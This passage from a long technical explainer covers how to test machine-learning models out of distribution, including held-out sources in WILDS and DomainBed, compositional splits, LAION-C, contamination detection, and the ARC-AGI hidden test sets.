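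Measuring A(Q→Q) requires as much training data from Q as from P, which rarely exists. Koh and colleagues therefore mix some of Q into the training data where they can, and test on the rest of Q. In Camelyon17, they moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into training. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, about three times the standard error of the difference. So the shift accounts for at least about 12 points of the drop, and probably more, because a network can learn little about a hospital's staining from a single slide.

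The usual comparison can also make a shift look too small. In another of the ten tests, a network must identify from microscope images which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received. The sources are batches of laboratory experiments. Accuracy was 35.9% on held-out images from the training batches and 29.9% on new batches, a drop of 6 points. When half of the images from the new batches were mixed into training, accuracy on the other half was 39.8%. The shift therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and the new batches must have been somewhat easier than the old ones.

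When many sources are assigned at random, as the wildlife cameras were, the two groups should be about equally difficult, so the usual comparison is good enough. The average score across species, with rare and common species weighted equally, fell from 47.0 to 31.0 on the held-out cameras.

WILDS can't be used to estimate how often a new source lowers performance, because a dataset was included only if the shift caused a large drop in performance. Koh and colleagues left out several realistic shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including new places for a model that recognises objects seen from cars and new Yelp users for a model that judges the sentiment of reviews.

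### Choosing settings without the test source

Before training a network, engineers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. They usually try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data. When the test data come from a new source, it is less clear which data to use for this choice.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied this for *domain generalisation*, which means training on several sources, or domains, to do well on an unseen one. Their software, DomainBed, offers three ways of choosing:

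- *Training-domain validation* sets aside a fifth of each training source and keeps the settings that score best there. It assumes that the unseen source resembles the training sources.
- *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* trains without each training source in turn, keeps the settings with the best average score on the omitted source, and then retrains on all of them. It assumes that training and test sources are draws from one population of sources.
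- *Test-domain validation* keeps the settings that score best on labelled examples from the test source.

Test-domain validation leaks information even if the final score comes from fresh examples. Suppose one learning rate produces a network that relies on colour and another produces one that relies on shape, and both do equally well on the training sources. A researcher can use labelled examples from the test source to choose the better network, but the training method then gets credit for that choice. In real use those labels aren't available yet, and an engineer who had them could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, and they limited it to 20 looks at the test source per method.

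They used all three ways to compare eight specialised methods with plain training, which pools the sources and minimises the average error. They tested on seven image datasets, with 20 random settings for each method and test source. They ran everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. One specialised method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in every training source. One dataset consists of coloured digits, and the link between image and label differs between its domains.

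| Way of choosing settings | Plain training, average | Best specialised method, average | Plain training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No specialised method beat plain training by more than a point on average, whichever way the settings were chosen. On the coloured digits, IRM beat plain training by almost 12 points when the settings were chosen using the test source, but did no better than plain training when they were chosen using the training sources. A paper that reported only the 12-point gap, or that tuned IRM on the test source and plain training on the training sources, would have claimed a major advance.

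Plain training also beat the best published results on several datasets, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four visual styles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, and they acknowledge that some specialised methods might also improve with the same changes. The comparison does show that earlier papers had set their baselines too low.

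WILDS has a fourth way, which is to tune on a source used for neither training nor the final test. This is legitimate, and in Camelyon17 it worked better than tuning on the training hospitals. But copies of the network with similar accuracy at the tuning hospital still differed widely in accuracy at the test hospital, so tuning on one new hospital was a poor way to find a network that would work at another.

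### Later comparisons

Later work partly contradicts the finding that no method beats plain training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared ten methods using three different starting networks. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, came first with all three and beat plain training by 2.0 to 3.3 points.

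The ranking of the other methods depended on the starting network. Most researchers start from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. When the test source was also photographs, the training sources sometimes contributed very little. On Office-Home, retraining only the last layer gave 67.9%, while retraining the whole network gave 65.5%. The order reversed on another dataset when the test source was sketches. There, retraining only the last layer gave 45.9% and retraining the whole network gave 77.1%. Fishr, a recent method, dropped from third place to eighth when the starting network had been trained on unlabelled images.

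The same study measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing settings on the test source. On one group of photographs with different backgrounds, the gain was 1.26 points when the settings were chosen for a single source and 0.72 points when the same settings had to suit three. Testing each network on several sources therefore reduces this gain but doesn't eliminate it.

Many newer methods start from CLIP, which has already learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how well such a model matched each DomainBed test image with its correct label before any further training. After training, accuracy was close to perfect on the best-matched images and could be almost zero on the worst-matched. Recent methods did no better than older ones on the poorly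 matched images, so much of the apparent progress seems to come from the starting model. However, some of the poorly matched images may just be difficult, since Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about why an image matches its label well or badly.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026), Dong, Li and colleagues repeated the exercise for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and describe the gains of eight specialised methods over plain training as marginal. That is fair for judging sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and plain training 65.6%, but less so for diagnosing faults in motors, where the figures were 78.2% and 69.9%. The best method also changes from task to task. The one that did best on kitchen videos in two of four combinations of inputs came last on motors. The 8-point gain on motors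 is probably too generous, because it comes from picking the best method after seeing the scores on the test source. A network trained on the test motors scored 99.9%, so impossibly hard items don't explain the low scores.

Training-domain validation is still used, for example in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which keeps the test source out of every decision. This keeps the test independent within a single study, but not when a whole field uses the same benchmark for years, because researchers drop the ideas that score badly on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls benchmarking domain generalisation contradictory, since every evaluation on the new domain uses information from that domain.

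### Holding out combinations

A test can also combine familiar parts in new ways. Someone who understands "Who directed the film?" and "Did Anna produce the film?" also understands "Who produced the film?" To test whether a model can generalise this way, a *compositional split* keeps certain combinations out of the training data but includes all their parts.

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, made such splits for CFQ, a set of about 239,000 English questions that a model must translate into the database queries that answer them. They generated the questions from rules, so they knew exactly what went into each one. *Atoms* are the basic building blocks, such as individual verbs and grammatical rules, and *compounds* are the ways of combining them. In a good split, the training and test sets have nearly the same atoms in nearly the same proportions,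 but very different compounds.

To measure the difference, let pₖ be the share of atom or compound k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. The divergence is

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖᵅ qₖ¹⁻ᵅ

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats training and test alike. For compounds, α is 0.1, so the divergence depends more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often it does.

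For example, a dataset might combine two verbs, "direct" and "produce", with two forms of question, "Who …?" and "Did Anna …?". Half the training questions are "Who directed the film?" and half are "Did Anna produce the film?". The test set has the other two combinations in equal numbers. Each verb and each form appears in half the questions in each set, so the atom divergence is 0. No compound occurs in both sets, so every product in the sum is zero and the compound divergence is 1.

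Now suppose a share ε of the training questions uses the test's two combinations, split equally between them. The sum becomes 2 × (ε/2)⁰·¹ × (1/2)⁰·⁹ = ε⁰·¹.

| Share of training questions with the test's combinations | Compound divergence (α = 0.1) | Same calculation with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

If one training example in a thousand contains the tested combinations, the divergence halves when α is 0.1. With α at 0.5, the split would still look almost completely new, even though the model had seen every combination.

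The hardest CFQ splits have an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7. Three standard neural networks translated 97% to 99% of the questions correctly after a random split, but only 15% to 19% on average over three of these harder splits. The networks had been trained on the parts but could not reliably recombine them. Divergence doesn't fully measure difficulty, however, since one of the networks, a Transformer, scored about 35% on one high-divergence split and 8% on another.

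Later methods did far better. Furrer and colleagues (2020) reached a little over 40% with a large pretrained language model. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) reached 95% using only 1% of the training data. Its method prompted a language model to break each question into parts, chose worked examples to match those parts, and had the model build the query step by step. So the early failures did not show a fixed limit of neural networks. But the researchers supplied the idea of breaking the question into parts, so some of this generalisation is what Chollet would call the developers' own. The split also controlled only the examples taken from CFQ, not what the language model had already learned.

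### Sketches of lions and pizzas

To control everything a model has seen, researchers have to train it themselves. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of CLIP in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, whereas an earlier study had pruned test-like images from an existing training set. The 2025 study used 345 kinds of object, such as lions and pizzas, in photographs and in five other styles, including clip art, paintings and sketches. In CFQ's terms, the objects and styles are the atoms, and "sketch of a lion" is a compound.

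Fifteen of the objects were reserved for testing. Each model classified sketches of these 15, choosing from all 345 labels. The training sets were of comparable size and all included photographs of every object, so they differed only in their other images.

| Other styles in training | Sketches in training | Accuracy on sketches of the 15 objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 19.5% |
| All four | None | 30.1% |
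| None | The other 330 objects | 19.2% |
| All four | The other 330 objects | 28.1% |
| None | Objects outside the list of 345 | 27.1% |
| All four | Objects outside the list of 345 | 36.9% |
| All four | All 345 objects, including the 15 | 44.3% |

The 30.1% measures generalisation to an unseen style, since the model's training set had no sketches. Adding sketches of the 330 other objects slightly lowered accuracy, even though learning what sketches look like should have made the task easier. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned the shortcut that a sketch always shows one of those 330 objects, which is true in training but false for every test image.

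They checked this by replacing those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers. The model could still learn about sketches, but the shortcut no longer led it to a wrong answer on the list. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. The new sketches came from a different collection, which may have contributed. But when the researchers kept them and gradually removed the sketches of competing objects, accuracy also mostly rose, which favours the shortcut explanation.

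Holding out combinations can create a shortcut. If the training data has sketches of some objects but not others, style helps predict the label, much as the hospital predicted pneumonia in the X-ray study. The model may then score low on the held-out sketches because it favours objects it has already seen as sketches. A tester can check for this bias by counting how often the wrong answers are those objects.

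The rise from 19.5% to 36.9% closes about 70% of the gap to 44.3%. That ceiling is only approximate, because the model that scored 44.3% also trained on the competing sketches. A model trained on photographs and all the sketches, but not the other styles, scored 50.3%, and the rise closes 56% of the gap to that score.

The result also depends on the style. With the other styles and part of the test style in training, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 27.6% on clip art, but only from 34.1% to 34.6% on paintings. On very rough doodles, the model correctly named 50.7% of the objects it had seen doodled and 1.7% of those it had not. Kempf and colleagues found that the network processed doodles through more separate internal pathways than it used for other styles, which may be why knowledge of lions in photographs did not carry over to doodles.

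### How many sources, and how far away

A test can have thousands of images and still cover only one source. The Camelyon17 test has 85,054 squares, all from the fifth hospital. If the squares were independent, they would be enough to estimate a network's accuracy at that hospital to within half a percentage point. For a claim about new hospitals in general, the sample size is the number of hospitals tested, which is one.

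Accuracy at the two unseen hospitals was 84.9% and 70.3%. Neither hospital was a random draw, since the researchers used one for tuning and picked the other for its unusual slides. Even if both had been drawn at random from all hospitals, the best estimate of the average would be 77.6%, with a 95% interval of about 93 points either way, which covers every possible accuracy. With the same spread between hospitals, ten of them would narrow the interval to 7.4 points either way, and 30 to 3.9.

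A tester who only needs to know whether a model is good enough can count passes. If the model passes at all k hospitals drawn at random, then with 95% confidence the share of all hospitals where it would fail is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k). This upper bound is still 45% after passes at five hospitals, and falls to 26% with ten and 10% with 30.

Holding out a source removes it from the training data. Rotation helps, because each source can serve as the test once and as training data the rest of the time. However, rotation evaluates a training method rather than one finished model, and the results are not independent because the training sets overlap. Testers should report each source's score, since an average can hide large differences. Plain training in DomainBed averaged 85.7% on a dataset of four visual styles, but scored about 98% on photographs and 78% on cartoons. For this reason, *DGSAM* (2025)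 reports the standard deviation across test sources alongside the usual average.

How much the test source should differ from the training sources depends on the claim. To estimate performance at the next hospital, a tester should draw hospitals at random from those that might use the model. To find out where the model fails, the tester should pick the most unusual hospital, but should not present its score as typical. Related sources should stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. If two hospitals share a laboratory, training on one exposes the model to the other's staining. Similarly, when sketches were the test source, the most helpful addition to the training data was clip art, which resembles sketches.

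A held-out source can also be too different from the training data to be worth testing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to recognise cartoons, when a developer who needed that could label a few cartoons. Hospitals and cities make better tests because a company can't collect labelled data from every one of them before selling its product. But all five Camelyon17 hospitals are in the Netherlands, so no split of them can test whether a network would work in Brazil.

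## Checking that the test lies outside the training data

A test on a held-out hospital or image style measures strong generalisation only if the model was not trained on similar data. This was easy to arrange when researchers trained image networks on ImageNet, whose 1.3 million training images are mostly ordinary photographs. But nobody has looked through all the web images used to train models such as CLIP, and many companies keep their training data secret. A test that lay outside every model's training data ten years ago may now resemble data used to train most models.

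### Training a classifier to tell two data sets apart

The usual way to detect a shift is the *classifier two-sample test*. In the version that Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) analyse in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, the tester

1. takes equal numbers of items from the old data and the new data, and labels each item "old" or "new",
2. shuffles them and splits them into two parts,
3. trains a classifier on one part to predict the label,
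4. measures its accuracy on the other part, and
5. compares that accuracy with 50%.

If both sets come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess. Its accuracy on n items then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard error of √(1/(4n)), which is 1.58 percentage points for 1,000 items. An accuracy of 56% on 1,000 items is about 3.8 standard errors above chance, and luck alone would produce a result that high less than once in 10,000 tests.

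An accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence, because a small test often misses a small difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is 52%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a test on 1,000 items about a 35% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and a test on 10,000 items a 99% chance. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the method as unsuitable for small data sets, because items used to train the classifier cannot also be used to measure its accuracy.

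The classifier's accuracy also roughly indicates how much of the new data differs from the old. Suppose 12% of the new items are of a kind that never occurs in the old data, and the other 88% are ordinary. The best possible classifier labels the unusual items "new" and everything else "old", and it is right 56% of the time. A model tested on the new data could fail on every unusual item and lose at most 12 points, and its average score would not show that it got none of them right. A tester can avoid this by separately scoring the items that the classifier confidently labels "new".

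A classifier given only the inputs cannot detect a concept shift, such as a change in the criteria for a diagnosis. If the tester adds the diagnosis to each patient's record, the classifier can learn which combinations of record and diagnosis are new.

### Detectable differences that do not matter

An irrelevant difference can be easy to detect. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports a network that correctly identified which of three large collections an image came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, although all three hold a broad mixture of web pictures.

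Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, trace much of this success to image size. The collections differ in the original resolution of their images, and resizing an image to a standard size leaves faint traces. The earlier results contained a hint of this, since 20 expert observers averaged only 45.4% while a network with just 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou found that networks could name the collection even when the images were computer-generated patterns with no meaningful content.

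They then used software to group the real images by content, without giving it the collection each image came from. The groups matched the collections hardly better than chance. This is weaker evidence that the contents are alike, because the software may have separated animals from landscapes, say, and each group would then contain images from different collections even if one collection had somewhat more animals.

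A tester can reduce the problem by putting both sets through the same resizing and compression, starting from images of similar resolution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also recommend looking at the items the classifier was most confident about, which often reveals what it has learned. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) similarly found in *Failing Loudly* that classifiers trained to separate old data from new helped them judge whether a shift was harmful.

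Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built an alarm that detects harmful shifts without labels for the new data. It works with models that make predictions from tables, such as hospital records. The alarm briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying right on some labelled old examples. If the batch resembles the old data, these two aims conflict and the model gets worse on the old examples. If the batch is very different, the model can do both, and the alarm goes off. In their experiments, the signal grew with how much harm a shift did rather than how large the shift was.

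Checking whether a shift in the data harms a model's performance is useful to a hospital deciding whether to trust today's predictions. It does not show whether a test is out-of-distribution (OOD), because harm depends on the model as well as the data. A good model may cope with a large shift, and an OOD test should be able to show this.

### LAION-C

ImageNet-C, the collection of damaged photographs that exposed differences between the 50 copies of ResNet-50, was the standard test of robustness for years. Its noise, blur and other damage were new to a network trained on clean photographs. But when Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched for the names of these corruptions in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, they easily found pictures with similar damage. A model trained on LAION may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar damage.

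Their replacement, *LAION-C*, has six distortions that they expected to be very rare even on the web:

- *Mosaic* replaces each square of a grid with another picture of similar average colour.
- *Glitched* moves random blocks of the image sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- *Vertical Lines* redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- *Geometric Shapes* covers the image with 150 to 1,000 overlapping circles, stars and other figures.
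- *Stickers* covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- *Luminance Checkerboard* changes the brightness of the squares of a grid in an alternating pattern.

The researchers took 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. They applied each distortion at five strengths, which gave over 130,000 images. At the greatest strength, either people or a mid-sized network did no better than guessing.

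The LAION-C paper offers three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is: the search, a measured distance and the difficulty of the images. The search shows that ImageNet-C is familiar, but not that the new distortions are unfamiliar. Photomosaics and glitch art both exist online. If only one picture in 10,000 were a photomosaic, a collection of 400 million would contain 40,000 of them.

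The distance is the *Fréchet distance*, which compares two collections of images as a whole. A network (here one trained in the same way as CLIP) turns every image into a list of numbers. For each collection, the tester computes the mean μ of these lists and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. The distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows as the averages move apart, and the second as the patterns of variation differ. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

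This is reasonable evidence that LAION-C is the more unusual of the two. But no particular distance marks the point where data become out-of-distribution. Both tests also consist of altered ImageNet photographs, so part of each distance may come from the difference between ImageNet and LAION rather than from the distortions. A network could also learn a great deal from 40,000 photomosaics, but they would hardly change the average of 400 million images.

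### People and models on the same images

To find out how hard the images are for people, Li, Klein and colleagues tested 19 students in a darkened room. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and then the student had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The students had practised on other distortions and could earn a bonus for high accuracy. Each student classified 300 images with each of two distortions, so about six people saw each distortion.

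The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would score 6.25%. EVA-02-L is one of the best of the 58 vision models compared. ViT-H is a large network first trained on two billion LAION images. The last column shows its accuracy after further training on images with these distortions.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-02-L | ViT-H | ViT-H after practice |
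|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 76.4 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 87.7 |

The best models match or beat the best people overall. On the first three distortions, the differences are small and could be due to chance, since the standard error is almost 3 points with 300 images per person. On Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard, the model is far ahead. A few years earlier, people easily outperformed networks on distorted images. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 54.1% on a sample of the images, about the same as the best people.

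Higher accuracy is not evidence that the models recognise objects as people do. The models made different mistakes from people, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that they sometimes used the background. At the greatest strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object on average, but some of the surroundings may still be visible. The distortions do not remove the association between boats and water, so a model that identifies a boat by the water can still be right. LAION-C can therefore be well outside the training data and still allow models to use a shortcut they learned in training.

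The last column is a check on whether the distortions destroyed the information needed to classify the images. The researchers trained ViT-H on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same distortions. Its accuracy on images with the strongest Vertical Lines distortion rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the images must still have contained the information. This does not show that a person could have used it, and the researchers think the retrained network probably relied on features that people do not use.

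### Difficulty as evidence of a shift

The remaining evidence was that the models scored much lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. Li, Klein and colleagues interpret this as a sign that LAION-C is further from the training data. They reason that when a model solves a test almost perfectly, either the model generalises very well or the test is not strictly out-of-distribution.

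But the test is supposed to distinguish between those two explanations, so using the score to establish the shift is circular. If a test counts as out-of-distribution only when models score low on it, no model can ever pass an out-of-distribution test. One model scored 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard, which by this standard would make the test nearly in-distribution, yet there is no reason to think that web pictures with checkerboard lighting are common. A low score doesn't prove that a test is out-of-distribution either, because a very blurred photograph is hard to recognise however many blurred photographs a model has trained on.

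The practice experiment is better evidence because the images are equally difficult before and after practice. Practice raised ViT-H's accuracy by 42 points on Vertical Lines, 43 on Stickers and only 10 on Luminance Checkerboard. These gains are rough estimates of how much accuracy the network had lost because the distortions were unfamiliar. The gain in Camelyon17 from adding one of the fifth hospital's slides to the training data was a similar estimate. The ViT-H gains show that the network had not had enough practice with these distortions, but it may have had some.

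### Removing similar images or a whole style

Researchers can remove the suspect images from the training data and retrain the model, instead of creating new test images. Two studies did this with CLIP, and their results seem to contradict each other.

CLIP does far better than networks trained on ImageNet at recognising drawings of objects, such as those in the ImageNet-Sketch test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined a possible reason in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the duplicated sketches and 35% of those with no close counterpart in LAION.

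They therefore set out to make LAION no more similar to the test than ImageNet is. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A new CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained network that did equally well on ordinary photographs would be expected to score only about 14%, so very similar images explained little of CLIP's advantage.

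A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed a whole style from the training data instead. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, *renditions* (drawings, paintings and the like) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on most of these and used the classifiers to sort 200 million images. They kept only the 57 million that a classifier labelled as photographs with high confidence. They also removed stray photographs from the rendition tests.

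| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The filter had also discarded many ambiguous images, such as collages, and their absence could have caused the fall. The last row controls for this by showing that putting renditions back was enough to restore the score.

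The earlier study deleted sketches of dogs that closely resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left other sketches of dogs, cats and chairs. The later study still found around 11 million renditions in a training set that the earlier one had pruned for all its tests at once. Both results can be right, because CLIP does not need to have seen a near-copy of the test image but relies heavily on having seen other images in that style. The 2023 paper expressly declined to claim that it measured true OOD performance, because it had no clear way to define a style and remove all of it.

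The 2024 result is more relevant to a claim about unfamiliar styles. It still shows some generalisation, since 17.8% is far above chance for tests with hundreds of classes. This figure may be slightly too high. The filter was tuned to be right about 98% of the time, so about a million of the 57 million "photographs" could be something else. The stray photographs in the tests also affected the scores. Before the researchers removed them, the model trained only on photographs scored 22.0% on the renditions.

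### New elements that are not far away

A test can contain something absent from the training data and still be easy, because its items otherwise fall within the range that the training data covers. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, training models to predict a crystal's formation energy, which indicates how stable the material is. In each of more than 700 tests, they left one group out of the training data, such as every material that contains magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry.

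Most of these tests turned out to be easy. The researchers measured performance by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. On one large database, a neural network had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out a chemical element, and a much simpler method based on decision trees did so in 68%. The clear failures involved hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

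To explain the difference, the researchers compressed each model's internal descriptions of the materials into a two-dimensional map and measured how densely the training materials were packed around each test material. They call a test *statistically* OOD if some property is distributed differently from the training data, and *representationally* OOD if its items fall outside the region the training data cover. In one database, the training data covered 76% of the materials with magnesium but only 13% of those with oxygen. For the uncovered oxygen materials, R² was close to zero.

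In one disputed test, models were trained on simpler materials and tested on materials with five or more elements. Earlier work had presented success on this test as an emergent ability of large neural networks, but the map placed 92% of the test materials inside the region covered by the training data. Adding training data also had opposite effects on the two sorts of test. It steadily reduced errors on materials with five or more elements. But when the researchers left hydrogen compounds out of the training set and increased its size from 10,000 to a million materials, the average error on those compounds grew fivefold.

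The map does not depend on the test scores, so using it to judge whether a test lies outside the training data is less circular than using the test's difficulty. But it isn't fully independent of the model. A neural network learns its internal description of materials while learning to predict their energies, and may place new materials near the training data because it can treat them like the training materials. The conclusion is more convincing because the decision trees used descriptions designed by people, and these also placed 93% of the materials in one seemingly hard test inside the covered region. Flattening many dimensions into two can still distort distances, and the researchers had to choose how dense the training data must be for a region to count as covered.

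Whether a test case is new to a model also depends on how the model receives its data. Most of the models received an element as a set of properties, such as its position in the periodic table, so magnesium resembled elements in their training data. A language model that received the element only as a word did worst in most of the tests that left an element out of training, although it had done well on held-out data.

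### Selecting unusual items automatically

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai et al., 2026) automated the search for OOD items among existing photographs. The photographs show everyday scenes and city streets, with labels for the objects in them. Two models that match images with text, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each label fitted its image. A model flagged an object if the object's label scored below a threshold or if a different label scored higher. The flagged objects often looked unusual or had little to do with the main subject of the picture. Lin and colleagues call an object "simple" if only one model flagged it and "hard" if both did. People checked a sample.

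The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on whether an image contains a certain object, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o answered 92.0% correctly for ordinary objects, 73.4% for simple ones and 65.1% for hard ones.

These scores show that the models overlook many objects that are easy to miss, which matters for a driverless car. The evidence that the items are out-of-distribution is weaker. For models with open training data, Lin and colleagues searched the data for matches to items chosen by the same rules, and report very few matches for 49 of 50 models. This is relevant evidence, but it depends on what counts as a match. For models with secret training data, such as GPT-4o, the evidence is the fall in accuracy, which is circular in the same way as the argument from LAION-C's difficulty. As with ImageNet-A, selecting items that models get wrong also picks up some that are merely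 hard, such as a half-hidden bicycle at the edge of a street scene.

Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with other scoring models changed accuracy by at most about 2 points, so the choice of scoring model hardly matters. But all of these models learned to match images with text, and they may well do poorly on the same objects.

### When the training data are secret

If the training data are public, a tester can search them for *contamination*, meaning copies or close variants of the test items. Exact copies are easy to find, but *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) points out that items can also reappear as paraphrases or translations, which a search for matching text may miss. A language model can look for paraphrases, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes this as expensive and dependent on which model is used. Even if a search finds no contamination, the training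 data may still contain other items of the same kind. For example, the pruned LAION set had no near-copies of the test sketches but still contained millions of drawings.

Outsiders can't search a secret training set, but they can search public web data for the test items. The company may have trained on any item they find, but failing to find an item doesn't rule out training on it, because the company may have got it from somewhere else.

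Dates are often more informative. A model cannot have trained on a problem written after its training ended, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes tests that use competition problems from after that date. The cutoff must be the end of all training, including any later fine-tuning, and the model must not be able to look up the answers during the test. A recent date rules out copies in the training data, but it does not show that the distribution has shifted, as with new photographs from the same farm.

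Testers can also look for signs in the model's behaviour that it has seen the test items. If they have access to its probabilities, they can check whether it assigns unusually high probability to the text of the items. If they see only its answers, they can alter an item and check whether the model restores the original. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes most such methods as a guiding prompt combined with a change to the text. For example, a tester could remove a name from a puzzle and ask the model to fill it in. The missing detail should be arbitrary, because a capable model can work out anything that follows from the rest. Occasionally a sign appears without prompting, as when a model's reasoning used the colour codes of the ARC-AGI puzzles although nobody had given it the codes.

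These signs are often too weak to show whether a model trained on the test. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which it was difficult to distinguish items that modern language models had trained on from items they had not, and others in which small changes of wording changed the result. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried a range of methods on versions of the language model OLMo 2, and none reliably identified which part of a benchmark the model had trained on.

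Pooling many items helps only if the comparison is fair. Suppose a method flags 60% of 1,000 benchmark items as seen in training, and 50% of 1,000 items that the model cannot have seen. The method is of little use for judging any single item, but the 10-point gap is about 4.5 standard errors. The gap could mean that the model trained on the benchmark, or that the unseen items are newer and discuss less familiar subjects. A classifier two-sample test can check for such differences between the sets. If the classifier easily separates them by topic or style, the comparison may have measured that difference instead of contamination.

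*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that testers who report "no contamination detected" say that the result holds only for the method they used and the access they had. The report should state what they searched for, how often the method raises false alarms, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff.

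## Keeping a test outside the training data after release

A test that is absent from every model's training data at its release can be part of that data a year later, because people post solutions and write practice problems, and companies train their next models on them. ImageNet-C lost its novelty this way before LAION-C replaced it. The same has probably happened to ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that Chollet started in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, has replaced the test twice and is preparing a fourth version.

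### Coloured grids

A task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every task follows a different logic, so nobody should be able to prepare for a particular one.

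The puzzles assume only *Core Knowledge*, a set of basic ideas that children acquire before about the age of four. These include the ideas that things hold together as objects and that a closed shape has an inside and an outside. None of the puzzles requires language or facts about the world.

The Foundation publishes some tasks and keeps the rest in two hidden sets. It uses the *semi-private* set to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers, where they could leak. It uses the *private* set to decide its competitions, and only a few trusted parties have access to that set. In ARC-AGI-2, each hidden set has 120 tasks.

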